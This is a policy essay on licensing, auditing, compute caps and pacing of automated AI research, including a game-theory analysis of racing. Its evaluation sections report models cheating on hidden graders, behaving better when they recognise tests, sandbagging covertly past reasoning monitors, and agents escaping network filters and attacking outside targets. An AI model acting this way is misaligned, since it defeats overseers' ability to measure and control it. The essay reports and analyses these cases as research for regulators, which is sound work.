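METR usually measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. A legislature might reasonably want to use this number to decide when a model needs a licence, because a model that can do weeks of engineering on its own is more useful for automating AI research.

METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways but couldn't get one reliable number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by finding information about the hidden checks that would grade its work.

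| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given, since the estimate is beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row alone runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. If a law required a licence for any model with an estimate above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's normal rule but would need a licence under the other two.

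No scoring rule solves the problem of models cheating on tests. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score and faces less regulation. If it counts as success, the score partly measures flaws in the test. Excluding attempts that involve cheating removes several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a developer and a regulator could dispute the phrasing of a prompt in court.

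AISI found that an agent's measured ability also changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing power it may use. A legal threshold based on measured ability would therefore have to specify a limit, and a wealthy user could exceed that limit soon afterwards.

METR still judged, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with that judgement, as it puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. An agency could use this kind of evidence if the law gave it room for judgement, but not if the law relied on a single number.

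### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut such behaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But after training, the models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to remove these mentions, the models broke rules more often, so recognising the test probably explained part of the improvement.

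The 2026 figures are higher. OpenAI reports that Apollo found remarks about being in a test in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a pass mark. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction *q* of them. Then:

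misbehaviour in real use = misbehaviour in tests ÷ (1 − q)

If the law allows misbehaviour in 1% of cases and examiners measure 0.5%, the model passes. But if the model recognised half the tests and behaved well in all of those, its real rate is 1%, which is at the limit. If it recognised 90% of them, its real rate is 5%. Examiners don't know what share of the tests a model recognised, because they can only count the suspicions it writes down. GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. AISI estimates that, without it, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

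The error can also go in the other direction, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people. AISI often saw Astra consider that its surroundings might not be real, and doesn't yet know how much this affected the results.

Some evidence suggests that Astra's improvement is real. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53% less often with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Replaying ordinary work seems to work better than inventing dramatic scenarios, because Astra mentioned a test in only 9.6% of the replayed tasks.

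A model can also undermine a test of ability by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide the underperformance, a monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

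Nobody has shown that Astra does this without instructions, but a developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could give the instructions itself. Volkswagen similarly used software in its diesel cars until 2015 that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars on ordinary roads, and an AI regulator would also need to sample ordinary work inside the company.

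### Can auditors be independent, and do they have enough time?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

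Auditors' dependence on the laboratories also creates the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators. Auditors want the laboratories "to continue to work with us", Saurous said, according to Jefferson Public Radio. METR already works without payment, so ending payments would not relieve this pressure. State officials could assign auditors to companies, as California's experts suggest, but the auditors would still need a legal right to enter.

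Government testers don't depend on laboratories for their income, but they often have too little time. AISI didn't have enough time to finish testing whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring while acting as an agent. Summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from up to 80% of some long runs. Apollo had three days with the model. For comparison, its median run on Zero Energy took almost 43 hours, so an examiner with three days would have little time to correct a mistake and start again.

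Good tests also take a lot of skilled work. AISI needed five months, a security company and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre to produce Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it on its first attempt. AISI's forecasts have also gone out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months, and the next models improved even faster than that, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. Auditing every major internal use in advance would require many more people who can build such tests, and the audited companies want to hire the same people.

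### Drug approval

Supporters of licensing often point to medicine. Since 1938, the United States has required evidence that a drug is safe before it goes on sale. The requirement was introduced after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of thalidomide because the safety data were too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States.

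Several of the American cases came from samples that the manufacturer had given doctors before approval, supposedly for research. The rule covered only sales, so it missed these cases, much as a release audit would miss harm from a model that a company uses internally.

In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Defenders of the law replied that many older drugs were useless, and a review of products approved before 1962 found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

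Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell how much harm a delay did. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. Practolol then turned out to seriously damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use.

Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers, which the government could fix without lowering its standards. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers. A 2008 study led by the economist Tomas Philipson estimated that the resulting faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved and companies later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. This suggests funding enough AI examiners before requiring developers to wait for their reviews.

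Regulatory approval does not guarantee safety. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An approved drug's molecule at least stays the same, which makes it easier to regulate than AI models, which developers change every few months.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

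The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking, since they know the aircraft best and the agency can't hire enough engineers to replace them. American aviation became extremely safe under this system. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best evidence against outside audits. Two of the planes, flown by foreign airlines, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators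 later made public, 39% of respondents who did such work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

An AI developer's staff also know more about its models than any official does, so a regulator will probably have to delegate some checks to them. The Boeing case suggests that the regulator should check the most dangerous functions itself and examine them again when the company changes them. For RSI, those functions would include an agent's permission to alter training code or the systems that monitor it.

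Aviation regulators could also act once they knew about the problem. They grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months. AI auditors in the United States have no such power.

### What a pass and a fail establish

A failed safety test can prove that a model is dangerous, especially if the test measures ability. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, so a model with its safeguards off can break into that kind of network from that starting point. Failing a test of behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model might have acted differently outside a simulation, but it still justifies holding the model back until someone understands the result.

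A pass proves much less. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, but only in conditions like those of the test. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and told it what harm inaccurate data would do. The model falsified no data in 20,000 runs, which puts its failure rate in those conditions below about 0.015%. When it wasn't told about the harm, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than 11 times that limit.

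OpenAI tested its own models for the kind of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets in 55.4% of the hardest cases, and GPT-6 Astra attacked none. An auditor with only that test would have passed Astra, yet in AISI's simulation Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs. A regulator can therefore refuse permission when a model fails a test, but it still has to monitor how a model that passes behaves in use and be able to withdraw permission.

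## Are caps, checkpoints and delays a workable middle course?

A government could leave automated AI research legal but slow it down. Many of the researchers seem to want something like that. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories didn't choose the tools, but others have since proposed several.

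In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress. They identified three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. The first claim has some evidence. In an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The other two claims rest mostly on argument, but Fist and colleagues couldn't rule them out and thought that was reason enough to prepare.

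### Deciding in advance when to slow down

In their version of pacing, the government would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. The safety work could include defences outside the company, such as protection against engineered viruses. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. They mainly want to prevent daily jumps like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking.

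They would hold any policy to five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or does some other good, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

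Thresholds are politically attractive because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can agree to a limit they expect never to apply. But both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to measure it, and METR couldn't settle on one reliable time horizon even for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last criterion is also hard to reconcile with the plan, because a regulator would need a great deal of access and discretion to tell which research is dangerous.

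In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government does it badly. For now they recommend better information and more government expertise, and leave the thresholds to later analysis.

### Capping research compute

California's experts would go further, though their plan is not law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide their compute, but they would keep this voluntary and legally require only information about risk management.

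It isn't clear yet what the cap would cover. The California governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", which no disclosed system does. A cap on all compute for AI systems doing AI research would cover far more. The cap's effect also depends on whether it counts only the compute that runs the AI agents or also the compute used by the experiments they start. Suppose agents use 2% of a company's compute to design and launch experiments that use another 40%. A 10% cap would have no effect if only the 2% counted, but would be severe if the full 42% did.

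A rule that covers all research into more capable models, whoever directs it, avoids this problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting this research by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. A frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money, and their customers would probably get more computing power than before. In an emergency, the government could raise the customer minimum to 100%, which would amount to a pause.

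The safety minimum would be easy to abuse, because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for ordinary research would then be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. But researchers might keep their newest production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting at about 5% and raising the minimum once the arrangement seems to be working.

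*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from about a fifth to half. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the time to put more durable measures in place.

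Cutting capability research may also matter less than expanding safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can find extra compute for safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers lowered a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

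This is nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's plan, which protects customers' share of compute. But Gan's result depends on assumptions about how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows. And if the compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive just as soon, so legislators and auditors gain no time to prepare.

### Why a fixed percentage wears off

A cap limits how much computing power goes into research, but the danger depends more on how much research comes out. Very roughly:

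research output = share of compute × total compute × efficiency of research methods

Suppose a state caps research at 10% of a company's compute, and research methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, the 10% share produces as much research as 30% would today, even if the company buys no more chips. If the company also doubles its total compute, the 10% share produces as much as 60% would today.

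| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fixed 10% cap allows, with no new chips | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| What it allows if total compute doubles yearly | 10% | 60% | 360% |
| Cap needed to hold research steady, with no new chips | 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Cap needed if total compute doubles yearly | 10% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The top two rows are based on today's compute and methods. A growing company that spent 60% of its compute on research before the cap would return to its old level of research within a year. In practice it would probably take longer, because it would discover fewer efficient methods while doing less research, although it could still adopt them from published papers.

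A regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the cap and know how fast methods were improving. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ far too much to show this. If the efficiency of methods tripled over a year, it would rise about 32% each quarter, so a 10% cap would work like a 13% cap by the time the next quarterly report arrived. AI systems also get better at choosing experiments, which would make the same share more productive even if nothing else changed.

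A fixed limit on research compute, measured in chip-hours, would at least deal with growth in the total. It would also remove the incentive that a percentage cap gives companies to buy more chips for their customers so that they can do more research. A percentage cap also does nothing to reduce the leader's advantage. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for research, while one with 50,000 could use only 5,000.

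The AI Futures Project also objects to its own caps because a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Slowing down would help more later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

### How a company could disguise research

Wiblin worries that companies will relabel research to get around a cap. Suppose a company that has reached its cap wants a million solved programming problems to train its next model. It has an agent produce them and logs the job as quality testing for a customer product. The job does test the product in a sense, but a few weeks later the company uses the solutions to train the next model.

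In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) list the records that would make this harder. For each research job, the company would log who owned it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, the agent that started it, and any further jobs or agents it started. For customer traffic, the company would log the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of it was later used in training.

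An auditor could then start from the new model and work backwards. The training data would include the million solutions, the log would show which job had produced them, and the label on that job would be wrong. To hide this, the company would have to falsify several records that are supposed to agree. The auditor could also check the bills, because the company would have to explain a large amount of "customer" use that no customer pays for.

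Some gaps remain. The company has agreed not to keep records of certain customers' conversations, so the log would contain no transcripts of them to check. A company could also pay an outside firm to do the research on the firm's own chips and send back the results. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would rely partly on whistleblowers to report violations. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and mislabelled research because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying.

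One proposal would have companies publish their compute figures about every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they classify as harmless. The projects would be chosen at random, each with a chance proportional to the compute it uses. If 10% of the compute classified as harmless really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

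Dean and Larsen don't think their basic system could withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but they argue that stronger auditing could keep the error in companies' reports to around 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research, the most the cap allowed, could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap.

### Making models wait nine months

The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This directly targets the feedback loop in which AI models help develop their successors. If a company produces a new model every three months, the models doing its research would always be about three generations old.

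Burtsev's formula helps show the lag's effect. Gains can multiply at most once per development cycle, and a nine-month wait would lengthen a three-month cycle to twelve months. If each round of gains is 20% larger than the last, the gains would roughly double in size over a year without the lag (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1) but grow by 20% with it.

Unlike a fixed cap, the lag has a larger effect when AI is improving faster. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid therefore have little reason to oppose it, since if they are right it wouldn't change much. The public would also probably get to use a model before it did any research inside the company, which is the reverse of what happens now. And the lag would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage its successor or shape that successor to share its aims.

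The difficulty is deciding how old a model is, because companies update their models all the time. If every update resets a model's age to zero, a company that fixes a safety flaw loses the use of that model for nine months. If updates don't change a model's age, the company can keep training an old model with whatever it learns from the new one. A regulator would have to decide how much additional training makes a model count as new.

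Auditors would also need to decide which activity counts as helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Without the exemptions, a developer might have to study its newest model with tools at least nine months out of date. Dean Ball fears much the same harm from a broad ban.

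### Checkpoints and risk ceilings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Bodkin and colleagues describe his proposal as capability checkpoints, which tie the slowdown to what models can do. For example, once a model could carry out a month-long research project unaided, its developer might have to show that it could monitor such a model before training a better one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei has since published a second part that sets out five elements he wants in AI legislation and some steps Anthropic has taken alone.

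A checkpoint needs a numerical threshold, and Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed one for the automation figures they publish. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed using a different measure, perplexity, for pacing, and that it has published figures on how the perplexity of its base models has improved and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words.

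Perplexity changes smoothly, and measuring it doesn't depend on grading tasks that a model can cheat on. But a developer could raise or lower the score by choosing which text to test on, so a regulator would have to keep its own set of test text secret. More seriously, perplexity is measured on the base model, before post-training, so two models could have the same perplexity and still differ enormously in their ability to do AI research.

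In principle, the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and each company would have to stay below a limit of, for example, 1% a month. That limit is very high, since three companies each running a 1% monthly risk for 17 months would create a total chance of disaster of about 40%. The group offered 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone, starting from an illustrative 75% risk at full speed. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

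Unlike a compute cap, a ceiling of this kind would reward a company for using a safer but slower design. But nobody has a track record of estimating such risks accurately, and honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because the estimates depend on judgement.

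### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives a little evidence about slowing down in practice. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

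OpenAI halted training again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, it ended that run and said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Research agents need tools to run experiments, so a pause that broad should also have stopped those models from doing AI research. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. But by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists among that week's new models.

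Other AI companies didn't stop when OpenAI paused. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public, according to 9to5Google. Anthropic and Google had both released more models by the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Meta did delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but ETV Bharat reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

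The pauses show that a large developer can stop important work at short notice and start again within weeks, but they are poor evidence that voluntary pauses are enough. OpenAI acted after its agents had escaped, and it decided for itself when to resume. METR and others investigated the Hugging Face attack, but there is no public record of anyone outside the company checking that the paused work had stopped. A company that pauses alone also gives its competitors time to catch up, which the Institute for Progress's fourth criterion is meant to prevent.

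### Compared with bans and audits

The practical differences between the tools are easier to see side by side.

| Tool | What sets it off | How easily officials can reverse it | Cost of a mistake | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law taking effect, or a model reaching a forbidden level | Slowly, through a new law or a new agency | Useful research stops, or people do it in secret | Small hidden experiments |
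| Audit before use | A new model or a new internal use | Quickly for one model, by granting or withdrawing permission | A delay, or false confidence in a dangerous model | Behaving well only in tests |
| Compute cap | A fixed date, or a finding that the risk is too high | Quickly, by changing a number | Slower progress, or a cap too loose to matter | Relabelling research |
| Nine-month lag | The end of each model's training | Quickly, by shortening the wait | Safety researchers work with older tools | Updating an old model |
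| Capability checkpoint | A test score | Quickly, if officials accept the safeguards | A harmless model waits, or a dangerous one passes | Doing badly on the test deliberately |
| Risk ceiling | The assessors' estimate | At each new assessment | Arbitrary treatment of companies | Pressure on the assessors |

Caps and lags have an advantage over a ban when officials are unsure what they are dealing with. If a cap turns out to be too strict, companies still have their customers, staff and chips, and the government can raise the percentage the following week. An unnecessary ban would do more lasting damage, particularly if it carried prison sentences.

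The ease of lifting a cap is also a risk, because a company can keep buying chips for its customers while the cap is in force, then switch all those chips to research the day the government lifts it. The AI Futures Project calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder". It sees the danger mainly in international agreements that last for years, but raising the limit in steps would be wise even after a one-year cap.

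Caps, checkpoints and delays also can't replace audits. A cap depends on accurate records, and someone with access to the company has to check them, along with each model's age and test scores. Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking, and their task would be narrower than judging whether a model is safe. People would still argue about which chip-hours count as research, but an outsider can check the total against the log.

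Supporters of pacing disagree about when to begin. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the government's AI testing centre and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking only for himself. The AI Futures Project is confident that an aggressive slowdown would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting one today would clearly be good, while others consider it neutral or only weakly good. They all support a moderate trial now, such as reserving a minimum share of compute (5–20%) for safety, so that officials and auditors can learn how to run a slowdown.

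## If rivals will build it anyway, does restraint make sense?

Bans, audits and caps would slow the country that adopts them. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, President Trump gave the most common reason for refusing such limits. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (AP, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needs some safety measures but warned that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

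### The objection in full

Politicians usually put this objection in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. At least one rival will pursue RSI whatever the United States does.
2. Since the rival will go ahead anyway, American restraint would do little to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Coming second would be a disaster, because the winner could dominate everyone else.
4. No agreement would hold, because neither side could be sure that the other was keeping it.

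If all four are true, a country that holds back loses its position and gains almost no safety.

Some of the best arguments that a rival will proceed come from people alarmed about AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a moratorium that would start once a model showed dangerous abilities such as hacking. They point out that armed forces want those abilities, so governments would have the most reason to continue just when they were supposed to stop. Even Chinese officials who feared losing control of AI as much as anyone could still go ahead because they expected the Americans to.

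There may also be several rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most couldn't afford to train a frontier model, but a deal between Washington and Beijing wouldn't bind the few elsewhere that could.

People who fear coming second worry that a rival will gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one country to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects statements of this view before arguing against it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Hendrycks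 and colleagues compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Even supporters of a slowdown admit an agreement would be difficult. Amodei called the rivalry with China the hardest dilemma and said building strict enough checks could take years, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without checks would be useless, since each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

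Trump also argues that the danger is exaggerated. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the industry's warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and said that robots would not take over the world. If he is right, there is little reason for restraint, whatever China does. People who think the danger is real but unavoidable are making a different argument, which needs a different answer.

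### A game with one button

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, went to a meeting on AI safety in October 2026 where people disagreed about whether RSI is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer used a small game to find out when RSI fits that description.

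Two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who does gets a benefit of 1. Every RSI project also does expected damage *r* to each player, which is the probability that it causes a catastrophe multiplied by the damage that player would suffer. For example, if the damage would be 20 times the benefit of RSI, a 5% chance of catastrophe makes *r* equal to 1.

Conitzer first assumes that damages add up, so that two projects do twice as much damage as one. With *r* at 3/4, each player faces these payoffs:

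| | Rival proceeds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Refrain | −0.75 | 0 |

If the rival proceeds, proceeding is better than refraining (−0.5 against −0.75). If the rival refrains, proceeding is still better (0.25 against 0). Both players therefore proceed and get −0.5 each, though they would each get 0 if both refrained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as is every case where *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

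When *r* is below 1/2, both players are better off if both proceed. At *r* = 1/4, for instance, each gets 0.5. Trump and Huang seem to believe *r* is below 1/2. When *r* is above 1, a player's own project does it more harm than good, so it should refrain whatever its rival does.

This last result assumes that the damages from each project add up, and they might not. For example, if RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which, a second project would add no danger. The next table shows the payoffs under both assumptions when *r* is 3/2.

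| | Rival proceeds, damages add up | Rival proceeds, damages don't add up | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refrain | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If two players building it would do no more damage than one, each player should refrain if its rival refrains and proceed if its rival proceeds, because in the second case the danger already exists and joining in at least brings the benefit. Both refraining and both proceeding are therefore stable outcomes, and both players prefer the first.

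Conitzer compares this dilemma to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't. But if one neighbour always lights candles, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. He suggests that people could end up in this foolish position through habit, because they got used to small candles that never did any harm and kept lighting candles after the shops began to sell only huge ones.

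He thinks the damages are probably somewhere in between. Two projects that each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe have a 19% chance between them, so the second adds nearly as much danger as the first. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 75%, and the second adds only half as much as the first. American restraint would therefore be most useful if catastrophes come from mistakes that one project might make and another might avoid, and least useful if RSI is dangerous for a reason that applies to every project.

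### What if the side that refrains loses the race?

Conitzer assumes that a rival's RSI has no effect on a player apart from the shared damage. He says one could argue for a positive or negative effect instead, and that this wouldn't change his argument. The assumption matters a great deal to the national-security objection, though, because Aschenbrenner and others think the effect would be terrible.

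The game can be extended to include this fear, though the extension isn't in Conitzer's article. Suppose that a player who refrains while its rival proceeds suffers an additional loss, *d*. If damages add up, following a rival now makes sense whenever:

r < 1 + d

Without the loss, the limit was 1. If *d* is 2 and *r* is 3/2, for example, a country is worse off by 3.5 if it refrains while its rival proceeds, but by only 2 if it joins in. A country that would have stayed out under Conitzer's assumptions now has good reason to follow.

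Fear of losing can justify a country in following its rival, but not in starting a race that nobody else would have started. If the rival is refraining, a player that starts RSI gets 1 − *r*, regardless of the loss *d*. Going first therefore makes sense only if *r* is below 1.

In practice, a government won't know what its rival is doing. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival will proceed, it should proceed whenever:

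r < 1 + pd

With *r* at 3/2, this happens once *p* exceeds 25% if *d* is 2, or 5% if *d* is 10. A country that considers RSI a terrible idea might therefore start it because of a slight suspicion about its rival, and the rival might reason the same way. This is the most persuasive form of the national-security objection, because it works even if everyone agrees that RSI is dangerous and nobody wants to dominate anyone.

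The extension leaves out any extra payoff from dominating a rival. A government that valued world domination for its own sake would get more than 1 from going first, so it would accept a higher *r*. American and Chinese officials may each suspect the other side of valuing domination in this way.

| Expected damage, if damages add up | What each side should do | What restraint requires |
|---|---|---|
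| *r* below 1/2 | Proceed, and both gain | There is no reason for restraint |
| *r* between 1/2 and 1 | Proceed, though both would be better off refraining | Enforcement, since each side gains by cheating |
| *r* between 1 and 1 + *d* | Whatever the other side does | Assurance that the other side is refraining |
| *r* above 1 + *d* | Refrain | Nothing from the rival |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise does very little, because each side would break it even if it fully trusted the other. Restraint requires penalties or some other way to remove the advantage of cheating. When *r* is between 1 and 1 + *d*, neither side wants to cheat as long as it believes the other is holding back. Evidence of restraint can then be enough, and a country could supply some by visibly restraining its own companies.

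A country could also make its restraint conditional. A compute cap works better for this than a permanent ban because officials can lift it quickly. Congress could let the president suspend the cap if intelligence agencies found that a rival had started RSI. The country would then risk falling behind only during the time before the agencies found out.

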